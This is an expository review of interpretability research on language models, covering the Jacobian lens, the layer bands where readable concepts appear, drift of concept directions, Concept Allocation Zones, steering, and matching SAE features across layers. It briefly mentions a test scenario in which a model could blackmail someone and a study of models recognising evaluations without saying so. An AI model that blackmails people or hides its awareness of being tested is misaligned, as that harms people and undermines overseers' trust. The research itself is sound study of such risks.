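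The fraction is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each number in the final state with respect to each number in the earlier one. If the layers of the invented model respond in proportion to their input, raising the first number after layer 1 raises the second and third numbers of the final state by the same amount. The Jacobian turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 1), and the unembedding maps the third number to French. The J-lens therefore reads layer 1 correctly without being trained on the model's predictions.

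The lens uses an average of these matrices over source positions, target positions and prompts. Gurnee and colleagues took a thousand sequences of 128 tokens and computed one matrix per layer:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \geq t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h^{(l)})).$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_l$ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction at layer $l$ that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

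Without averaging over many prompts, the readout would mix a concept's general effect on what the model says with its effect in one particular prompt. For example, when a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a stronger signal for "spider" makes "8" more likely. In most other contexts, the signal wouldn't make "8" more likely, but it would often make the word "spider" more likely later in the text. Averaging should remove most of the effect on "8" and keep the effect on "spider". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives some support to this reasoning. In open models and on text not used to build the lens, J-lens directions had more consistent effects across contexts than random directions did.

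Averaging over later positions also matters. At the name "Michael Jordan", a model may already retrieve "basketball", though the word is unlikely to come next. A lens that includes effects on later tokens has a better chance of finding it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He points out that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that pairs of positions contribute unequally to the average. Most of the Jacobians' magnitude comes from the effect of positions on themselves and from a few positions with links to many others.

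Nanda also explains why derivatives might work better than a trained map. A map trained by regression captures whatever tends to be in the final state when "basketball" is in the current one, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger much of that later computation.

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that each required an intermediate concept found in neither the text nor the expected output. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that chain two facts and substantial on four other sets, including translation and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On the two-fact questions, removing the J-lens direction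 for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction that either of the other lenses gave for it.

The J-lens, though, predicted the next token worse than the other two lenses in most layers, while the tuned lens predicted it best at every depth. The choice of lens depends on whether one wants to know what the model will say or what information it is using in its intermediate layers. The prompt sets, which the J-lens's inventors chose, test the latter.

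### Where readable content begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues studied how readouts change with depth by sampling 25 evenly spaced layers, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. They first computed how similar the lens vectors for different tokens were to one another at each layer, then used CKA to compare these patterns of similarity between layers. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a small final one. In some models the change was more gradual, and sampling so few layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

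Other measures changed at about the same depths:

| Measure | First third | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between top tokens and the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Same top token at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors fill | Small | Large | Larger still |

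Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far from the rest, so a value near zero means no tokens stand out more than they would by chance. Gurnee and colleagues place the middle band between relative depths of about 0.38 and about 0.92.

In one test, the lens detected a concept that was strong in some layers but did not belong in the output. Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens decoded the middle layers as words such as "thoughts", "imagery" and "fruit", and "orange" ranked first for several layers. In the last layers, the top token was "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

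The middle band can also contain successive steps of a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the final token. All three numbers were absent for about the first third of the layers and then rose together. They separated from a depth of about 0.71. 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about 0.08 deeper, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Copying activations from one run to another confirmed that each number affected the computation at the depth where the lens showed it. Csordás and colleagues had found little sign of such stepwise calculation in the upper half of Llama 3.1 8B, so either Opus 4.5 uses its depth differently or their test failed to detect it.

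The logit lens shows much of the same content, but in later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, it usually began to show useful intermediate concepts at a relative depth of around 0.62. Older results that relied on it may therefore place concepts too late. Curth and colleagues, for example, used it to find that family words became probable about two thirds of the way through, but the models may well have represented the relations earlier, in directions the lens does not decode.

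### How much of the stream the words account for

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the stream, so a weighted sum of enough of them could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums that use only a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, and only positive weights. A state's J-space component is the sum in this set that is closest to the state.

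They chose 25 after measuring occupancy, the number of vectors that are active at once. To measure it, they rebuilt each state from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped less than adding a vector from a random control set. Occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers, then levelled off at a median of about 25. The active vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the states beyond what the control set explained, so most of what distinguishes one state from another is outside this vocabulary of words.

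Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the capacity as a few dozen concepts at a time. This is probably an overestimate, because several vectors can express a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 tokens at any point, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two were at a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 names appeared after the first few items, including names the model had not yet read, so the vectors seem to have represented the category as a whole.

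The J-space affects the model's answers more than its small share of variance suggests. Gurnee and colleagues made concept directions without the lens, by subtracting average activations, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance. They then told the model to choose an item from a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice by swapping either the J-space components or the remainders, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space components brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

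The same word can also have different effects at different depths. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model had either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" at depths of 0.75–0.92 made the model less likely to say "France" on both tasks. Removing it at 0.38–0.54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model therefore needed the early signal to avoid the word but mostly not to produce it, a difference that a lens reading "France" at both depths does not reveal.

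### A test of the onset without the lens

All these measures of the first boundary depend on the J-lens, so the boundary could be an artefact of the method. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, $e_A$ and $e_B$:

$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

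They increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the stream at that position at each layer. If $h_\alpha$ is the state that a blend produces at some layer, its position between the two pure states is

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert^2}.$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, and calculating it requires no lens. A mixture of 30% A and 70% B would give a share of 0.3 if a layer passed on the blend unchanged, and a share close to 0 if the model had settled on B.

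The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From a depth of about 0.38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some threshold. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the blends that were most ambiguous on average. In early layers, the shares for individual prompts clustered around 0.5, but by the middle of the band most were near 0 or 1. The model was treating each blend as one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

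The test came partly from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available through a sudden, all-or-none amplification called ignition. In their contribution to the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, had objected that an earlier draft did not demonstrate ignition, and proposed using stimuli of graded strength. They regard the new results as evidence that the representation quickly changes from ambiguous to all-or-none as depth increases. They also suggest that successive layers could serve some of the functions that feedback over time serves in the brain.

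The result makes it less likely that the boundary at 0.38 is purely an artefact, since a measure independent of the lens changes at about the same depth. But the change is less abrupt than a single boundary suggests. The range of $\alpha$ over which the share went from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between depths of about 0.21 and 0.42, so the model begins to settle well before the band starts. The experiment shows when the model settles on one of two countries, not when a country first becomes readable. With an unmixed embedding, the country's identity is in the stream from the start, and the J-lens showed it after only a few layers, so the lens's early readouts are not always empty.

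### What a lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector per token, which is a serious limitation because many concepts have no single-token name. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone, the lens showed only "black", the first piece of "blackmail". For photosynthesis it showed "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the model's states at the last position, and computed a direction that separates these states from those for other words. On prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers.

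Even a perfect list of words would leave out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement, a question or a false belief. Some readouts in the middle layers also make no sense to people, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or content that nobody has recognised.

A model can use information that does not appear in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping the vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The lens showed the line length only when the model had to state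 it or reason with it.

The empty readout in the early layers is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Early layers may not yet contain concepts in a form that could lead the model to put them into words, or they may contain them in a form that the averaged Jacobian cannot read. For example, averaging could hide an early signal for French that made French words more likely when the model continued a text, and less likely by the same amount when it translated the text into English. If the two tasks were equally common, the average effect would be zero and the lens would show nothing, even though the model used the signal in both tasks and a linear probe would find it.

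Some evidence suggests that the method is partly responsible for the empty readout in early layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, mentions a later variant, the R-Lens, which limits the error that builds up as derivatives pass back through many layers and reads early layers more cleanly. Lad and colleagues' probes for word meaning also became steadily more accurate through the early layers, so those layers must contain at least some information about meaning. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applies the J-lens to models that reuse their layers, argues that the lens's failures can be informative because nobody fitted it to produce good readouts. On that view, the empty readout shows that Sonnet 4.5's early states have no consistent average effect on particular words, but it doesn't show that the concepts are missing.

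### Tests on open models

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They computed the lens from only 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten prompts gave better results than the other two lenses. Comparing lens vectors between layers again produced blocks, but they were less distinct. Nanda counted four or five bands, including two or three overlapping ones that made up the middle region.

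The translation and misspelling tests replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests did not. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On questions that chain two facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen was using the intermediate concept, though Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in a space that the J-lens can partly read, but doubts some of the finer claims about its structure.

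The Qwen experiments also showed how much the readout depends on the vocabulary. Some of Qwen's tokens are whole Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean". These phrases appeared in the readout at the end of ambiguous lines, shortly before "song" or "poem". When the researchers suppressed them, the model missed puns and failed to continue rhymes more often. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar concepts, which the J-lens cannot show because no single token names them.

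*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, reports a less favourable result for a much smaller model. At all 11 layers tested, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did, and at the first of them it ranked the answer about 11,000th. Computing the lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 made essentially no difference. Poor next-token prediction is not surprising, since Gurnee and colleagues found the same in Claude. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on a task where, according to the post, its theory implies it should do better. GPT-2 may be too small to have much of a middle band, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with model size.

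Other researchers have begun to apply the depths found in Claude to different models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, converts the 38–92% depth range into layers 24 to 58 of the 63 for which it has a lens. Choosing the layers in advance prevents the researchers from picking whichever ones give the best result. However, using Claude's range assumes that the band lies at the same relative depth in another model, and the Qwen replication suggests that this needs checking each time.

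## Does a concept keep the same direction?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens disagree partly because they deal differently with drift, the change in a concept's direction from one layer to another. Researchers can measure drift directly by estimating a concept's direction separately at each layer and taking the cosines between these directions. If the direction for "French" at layer 10 has a cosine of 0.9 with the one at layer 11 and 0.3 with the one at layer 20, it turns by about 26 degrees over one layer and about 73 degrees over ten.

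This can happen even when the stream as a whole barely changes direction, since the large component that all texts share cancels in the subtraction. Let $v^{(l)}$ be the average stream on French texts minus the average on English texts, and let $g^{(l)}$ be the same difference between the average updates that layer $l$ adds. Because the stream is a sum,

$$v^{(l+1)} = v^{(l)} + g^{(l)}.$$

If $g^{(l)}$ is at right angles to $v^{(l)}$ and half as long, the cosine between the old and new directions is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.89.

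The old signal can remain when a direction drifts. In this example, all of $v^{(l)}$ is still in the stream, with a new component added to it. In the invented four-layer model, layer 2 deleted the signal from the first number and wrote it into the second. Projecting the new difference onto the old direction distinguishes the two cases, because the result stays the same in the first and drops to zero in the second.

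### What noise does to the cosines

A concept direction is an estimate from a limited number of texts, and two estimates of the same direction never agree perfectly. If they come from different texts, their errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the expected cosine with $n$ pairs of texts per estimate is about

$$\cos(n) = \frac{1}{1 + c/n},$$

where $c$ is large if the difference between the two texts varies a lot from pair to pair. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, gives typical values of about 49 for the model Gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. With 125 pairs, the formula gives cosines of 0.72 and 0.97. A direction in Gemma that had not moved at all would therefore seem to have turned by 44 degrees. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 would take about 930 pairs in Gemma and 63 in GPT-2. The concepts themselves are not faint in Gemma, since linear probes trained on half the pairs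 sorted the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 or more.

Independent errors in estimating a concept's direction at each layer lower the cosine between two layers by about the same amount whether the layers are near or far apart, whereas drift usually makes the cosine keep falling with distance. But researchers usually pass the same texts through all the layers, so the errors are not independent. For example, if the French texts happen to mention more dates than the English ones, that difference affects the estimates at both layers and makes them agree more than independent estimates would.

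### A rotation that concepts share

The clearest measurements of drift are for mathematical concepts. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) used a language model to write up to 90 short texts about each of 201 concepts, such as group, tree and induction. Gangloff then ran the texts through four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each concept, Gangloff averaged the activations at the last token and subtracted the average over all concepts. When Gangloff instead subtracted the average over a single set of general texts, the directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68–0.84. They all contained a large component for mathematics in general, so their measured drift would mostly have been the drift of that component.

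The cosine between a concept's directions at neighbouring layers was 0.88–0.90, and it decayed over about 10 to 11 layers. How far a direction gets at this rate depends on whether successive turns are related. If every layer turns it at a cosine of 0.89 towards somewhere unrelated to its earlier positions, the cosines multiply:

$$0.89^4 \approx 0.63, \qquad 0.89^{10} \approx 0.31.$$

If every layer instead turned the direction further in the same plane, by about 27 degrees per step, the angles would add up and the cosine would be −0.32 after four steps. If the direction stayed fixed and the estimates differed only because of independent noise, the cosine would be 0.89 however far apart the layers were.

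The measured values best fit a direction whose turns from layer to layer are unrelated. Neighbouring layers had cosines of 0.87–0.96, which would compound to 0.57–0.85 over four layers if the turns were unrelated. In the same test, the measured cosine over four layers was between 0.58 and 0.79, depending on the model. The decay over 10 to 11 layers may be slightly slower than unrelated turns would produce. If 10 to 11 layers is the distance at which the cosine falls to $1/e$, or 0.37, steps of 0.89 would reach that value sooner, after 8 to 9 layers.

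Gangloff then repeated the measurement on 20 pseudo-concepts, each made from 90 texts drawn at random from the collection. Their vectors reflect only random variation in the sample, yet they turned at the same rate as the vectors for real concepts. Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream, not of the concepts. A turn in the direction for "group" between two layers therefore does not show that those layers are processing that concept.

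The relations between concepts hardly changed. Gangloff computed the similarity between each pair of concepts at every layer, and the resulting tables correlated at 0.98–0.99 across layers. If "ring" is close to "field" and far from "tree" at one layer, the same is almost certainly true at another.

A rotation would explain both results, because it turns every vector but preserves the angles between them. To test this, Gangloff took pairs of layers and used three quarters of the concepts to fit a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. Gangloff then used the map to predict the remaining concepts' directions at the second layer from their directions at the first.

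| Distance between layers | Cosine with the true direction, no map | Cosine with the true direction, shared map |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four layers | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

Much of the drift is therefore common to all the concepts. The map does not remove all of the drift, and the rest could be specific to each concept or could be noise.

The estimated directions are noisy. In the middle layers, two estimates of a concept's direction, each from half its texts, had a cosine of only about 0.70. By the formula above, two independent estimates from full sets of texts would reach about 0.82. Neighbouring layers have higher cosines, 0.88–0.90, only because both layers received the same texts and so share some of the same noise. Gangloff warns that this shared noise can inflate both the correlation of 0.98–0.99 and the success of the map. The rate of drift is probably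 more reliable, because if the noise turns at the same rate as the whole vector, as the results for pseudo-concepts suggest, the concept's part of the vector must turn at about that rate too.

The concepts stayed readable even as their directions changed from layer to layer. Gangloff scored every text by its projection on a concept's direction at the same layer and checked whether the concept's own texts scored higher than the others. The AUROC was about 0.5 at the embeddings, rose over the first quarter of the layers and then stayed between 0.72 and 0.79 until the second-to-last layer. No layer in that range was reliably the best. When Gangloff repeated the test on 30 random halves of the texts in the 64-layer model, the highest score came at layer 24 ten times and at layer 60 twenty times. Simple word statistics did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98, so these directions may represent little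 more than the vocabulary of a topic.

The cosines between layers also formed three blocks, with boundaries at relative depths of about 0.25 and 0.70 in all four models. The J-lens showed three blocks in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with boundaries at about 0.38 and 0.92. The two methods may be detecting different changes, or the models may differ.

### Concept Allocation Zones

Another line of work asks whether directions turn most while a concept is forming. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measures how distinct a concept is at each layer by comparing the distance between two groups of texts, $A$ and $B$, with the spread inside each group:

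$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(l)} - \bar h_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the groups' average activations, and each trace is the total variance of one group over all dimensions. If the averages are 3 apart and the variances are 4 and 14, the separation is $3/\sqrt{9}$, or 1. The formula includes spread in directions unrelated to the concept, so a linear probe could do well at one layer and badly at another even if $S$ is the same at both.

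Separation often has several peaks when plotted against depth. Henry divides the stack at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks and calls each piece a Concept Allocation Zone. Every layer belongs to a zone, including layers where separation is low. A concept has 2.20 zones per model on average. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, separation for the order of events in time peaks at layers 4 and 12. The number of zones depends on the minimum height set for a peak. For seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, lowering that minimum from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total from 7 zones to 10.

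Where a concept had a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine between its directions at the two peaks ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, well above chance. The sample is small, with 34 cases and only four models for one of the concepts. Henry leaves open whether the peaks are two separate representations or one direction that turns gradually. At Gangloff's rate of drift, the cosine would fall to 0.41 after about 8 layers and to 0.12 after about 18, so gradual turning could explain the whole range. The first version of Henry's paper described an abrupt transition between the peaks. Henry withdrew this claim in the second version because a later check found no reliable match between zone boundaries and the layers where directions turned sharply.

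*Geometric Evolution Maps* follows the directions through each zone. Henry used 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency, with about 250 pairs of texts for each, and 29 models with 6 to 48 layers. Between the first and last layers of a zone, the average cosine was 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. Henry ignores the sign of the cosine, so a direction that reversed would appear unchanged. To measure noise, Henry split the pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models, so a direction that did not drift should have a cosine close to that between the first and last layers.

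The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Henry acknowledges, because the 0.970 figure comes from the peaks, where the signal is strongest, and estimates at the start of a zone are noisier. But the noise would have to be extreme to explain the result. If errors are independent and the direction doesn't change, the expected cosine is the square root of the product of the two layers' self-agreement. If the last layer's estimates agree at 0.97, a cosine of 0.285 would require the first layer's estimates to agree at only about 0.08. A few zones may be that noisy, particularly those that begin in the earliest layers, but zones are unlikely to be that noisy on average.

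A more serious problem is that wide zones give lower cosines than narrow ones. In a 24-layer model with two or three zones per concept, each zone has roughly 11 layers, or ten steps from first to last. If the cosine between neighbouring layers is 0.89 and the turns are unrelated, the cosine between the first and last layers is 0.31. Henry's average is therefore close to what steady drift would produce in a model of that size, whether or not a concept was forming there. But the turning seems uneven, since the cosine between neighbouring layers at the sharpest turn, averaged over all combinations, was only 0.62.

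### The handoff layer

Henry's aim was partly to find better probes. If a direction turns while a concept forms and then settles, a probe taken after it settles should be better than one taken at the peak. Henry therefore took the direction at a zone's last layer and applied it at the next one, called the handoff layer. To test these probes, Henry ablated the directions at the handoff layers of all of a concept's zones at once and measured how much separation remained at the model's final layer. This removed more separation than ablating at the peaks in 341 of the 493 cases (69%).

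However, the handoff layer can never come before the peak and usually comes after it, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore what the ablation removed. A control in the first version of the paper didn't rule out this explanation, because it compared ablation at every handoff layer with ablation at just one other layer, chosen to match the depth of the shallowest handoff. On a rerun, ablation at the handoff layers worked better in 94.5% of cases, but it covered 2.57 layers on average instead of one and reached deeper into the model.

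When Henry compared the handoff layers with the same number of control layers at matched depths, the handoff layers outperformed the controls in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), no better than chance. The second version withdraws the claim that settling matters and attributes most of the handoff layers' advantage over the peak to depth. Leaving out four models with known measurement problems raises the rate to 61.2%, but that result depends on which models are excluded and how the scores are averaged, and Henry does not rely on it.

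It is also unclear whether the direction settles. For zones that end before the model's last layer, the average cosine between the direction at the zone's last layer and the direction at the handoff layer is 0.828. This is a slightly larger change in direction than Gangloff found between ordinary neighbouring layers, although the models and concepts were different. Including the zones that end at the model's last layer raises the average to 0.906, but for those zones the calculation compares a direction with itself.

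Henry wrote all of these papers alone, and the second versions, from August 2026, correct the first ones extensively. They lower the average number of zones per concept from 3.4 to 2.20 and withdraw claims about model size and attention designs. The evidence confirms none of the seven predictions that Henry published in advance. One was that concepts form in a similar order in different models. The first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.473, but a recomputation gives 0.05. The correlation is 0.43 if a concept's main peak is defined as its tallest one instead of by Henry's composite score. The low cosines within zones do not depend on the withdrawn claims, and Gangloff's measurements make them plausible. There is much less support for treating zones as stages in a concept's formation.

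### Using one layer's direction at another

A probe trained at one layer should usually work reasonably well at the next, but it becomes less reliable with distance. If the cosine between a concept's directions four layers apart is 0.63, the old probe captures 63% of the difference between the two groups of texts at the new layer. Whether this is enough to separate them depends on how much the texts vary along the old direction for other reasons. Later layers may also shift the scores of all texts up or down, and a large enough upward shift could put every score above the probe's threshold, so that it classifies every text as positive. The AUROC would not show this shift because it depends only on the order of the scores.

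The simplest remedy is to estimate a new direction at every layer. Running the model once on each text gives the activations at all of them, so this takes little extra work if the labelled texts are still available. Without those texts, a map fitted on other concepts could convert the old direction into one for the new layer. In Gangloff's test over four layers, this raised the cosine similarity with the correct direction from 0.58–0.79 to 0.79–0.91. The test covered only mathematical concepts, and a map learned from them might not work for a concept such as deception.

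Steering a model by adding a vector to the stream has a similar problem. If a steering vector has a cosine of 0.63 with the local concept direction, it must be 1.6 times as long as a perfectly aligned vector to give the same push along that direction. It then also pushes the activations at right angles to that direction, by about 1.2 times the intended amount. The vector can only be lengthened so far. In Gangloff's steering experiments, the text became incoherent when the added vector was longer than about 0.55 times the usual length of the activations.

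Some preliminary evidence suggests that following the drift helps. Henry mentions a pilot on sentiment in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the deepest zone, adding the same direction at every layer had almost no effect, while adding each layer's own direction had the strongest effect of any method tried. But in shallower zones, a single direction taken from the end of the zone had a stronger effect when steering at one point. Nobody independently checked whether the text was still coherent at the strongest setting.

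A direction taken from the right layer may still steer poorly. Gangloff compared each mathematical concept's direction with the direction at the same layer that, according to the J-lens, most raises the score of the concept's name. The cosines ranged from −0.08 to 0.11, and steering with the concept directions had little effect on what the models wrote. For emotions, the average cosines were somewhat higher, at 0.06 and 0.09 in the two models tested, and the concept directions raised the scores of the emotions' names much more than the mathematical directions raised those of their concepts.

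A direction's effect also depends on the texts used to build it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the methods subtracted average activations at each layer separately, and the researchers added the resulting vectors over a band of middle layers. Directions built from descriptions of personality changed the models' answers to questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but didn't change their behaviour in card and balloon games in any of 40 tests. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had only weak effects on the questionnaires.

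Within the same layer, the directions that changed answers were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour. A low cosine between a risk-taking direction from layer 10 and one from layer 20 is therefore evidence of drift only if both come from the same kind of text. Directions from different kinds of text could be just as far apart within layer 10.

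## Can features found at separate layers be matched?

To follow an SAE feature through the layers, researchers first have to decide which feature at the next layer, if any, continues it. Concept directions avoid this problem because they are labeled, so the "French" direction at layer 5 can be compared with the "French" direction at layer 6. SAE features have no labels, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer from a random starting point, so feature 812 at layer 5 is unrelated to feature 812 at layer 6. The two SAEs may also divide the same material differently. One might have a single feature for French, while the other has separate features for French recipes, French news and French poetry.

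### Three signals

Researchers match features by their directions, by the texts on which they are active, or by how strongly one would activate the other.

Comparing directions takes the least computation, because it needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. The cosine between feature $i$ at layer $A$ and feature $j$ at layer $B$ is $d_i^{(A)} \cdot d_j^{(B)}$, where each $d$ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1. Because of drift, even a perfectly preserved concept will usually have a cosine below 1.

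Researchers compare two features' activity by running text through the model, recording how strongly each feature activates at every token, and computing the Pearson correlation. This takes a lot of text because each feature is rarely active. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, but 86% of the possible feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer.

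The third signal combines one SAE's decoder with the next SAE's encoder. When feature $i$ is active with strength $z_i$, it accounts for a component $z_i d_i^{(A)}$ of the stream. If that component reaches layer $B$ unchanged, it adds $z_i\,(e_j^{(B)} \cdot d_i^{(A)})$ to the input of feature $j$, where $e_j^{(B)}$ is that feature's encoder row. The matrix product $W_{\text{in}}^{(B)} W_{\text{out}}^{(A)}$ contains the dot product for every pair of features. A high value suggests that one feature helps to activate the other, but the two may represent different concepts. For example, a "Paris" feature could help to activate a "European capitals" feature.

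Comparing features by direction can give a different result from comparing them by when they are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together, even if both SAEs reconstruct their input perfectly. For example, one SAE might have a feature for French in recipes and the other a feature for French in news, both with the same decoder direction. Their cosine similarity would be 1, although no text would activate both.

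An invented example shows how researchers turn such numbers into a history. Suppose the SAEs at layers 5 and 6 have three features each, with these decoder cosines:

| | "French" (layer 5) | "Food" (layer 5) | "Dates" (layer 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" (layer 6) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| "Recipes" (layer 6) | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| "Sarcasm" (layer 6) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If a score of 0.85 or more counts as the same feature and anything below 0.4 as no match, "French" persists, "food" changes into "recipes", "sarcasm" is new, and "dates" disappears because it has no successor. With a threshold of 0.95, "French" would no longer persist. If every feature had to have exactly one partner, the best arrangement would make "sarcasm" the continuation of "dates".

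### How long matched features last

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did require exactly one partner for each feature. They assumed that different layers have much the same features in a different order, and searched for the permutation $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \rVert^2.$$

They also included the encoder weights, though the decoders alone worked about as well. The SAEs they used keep a feature at zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$. Before matching, they multiplied each feature's decoder direction by $\theta$ and divided its encoder weights by $\theta$. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the direction's length reflect how strong the feature typically is. Since the stream grows with depth, the rescaling lets the comparison account for differences in scale, and it improved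 the matches.

The model was Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, with about 16,000 features per layer. A second language model compared written descriptions of the matched features. For features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost none of the matched pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to the SAEs, whose sparsity varied widely across those early layers. At layers 2, 3 and 4, the average number of active features was 141, 59 and 125. When they chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's state better.

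They also tried using the matching in place of a layer. They encoded the state before the layer, moved each feature's activation to its matched feature, and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse, but passing on the SAE's reconstruction of the earlier state worked about as well. So the matches preserved what was already in the stream but recovered little of what the skipped layer would have added.

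Balcells and colleagues found less stability when they compared the activity of features in GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 features at each layer. They counted a feature as persisting if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of some feature at the next layer. More than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. If half survived each step, regardless of how long they had already lasted, only about 3% would remain after five steps. Some features do last that long, such as one for the word "panic" that persisted from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

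A feature without a match could still be in the part of the residual stream that the next SAE fails to reconstruct. To check this, Balcells and colleagues projected that error onto the missing feature's old direction. They found no sign of the feature there and suggest that such features may have split or merged. They also found features that resemble logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active without two layer-1 features, one for Baltic countries and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Information about Estonia was present at both layers, but a search for close matches might still count the layer-2 feature as new.

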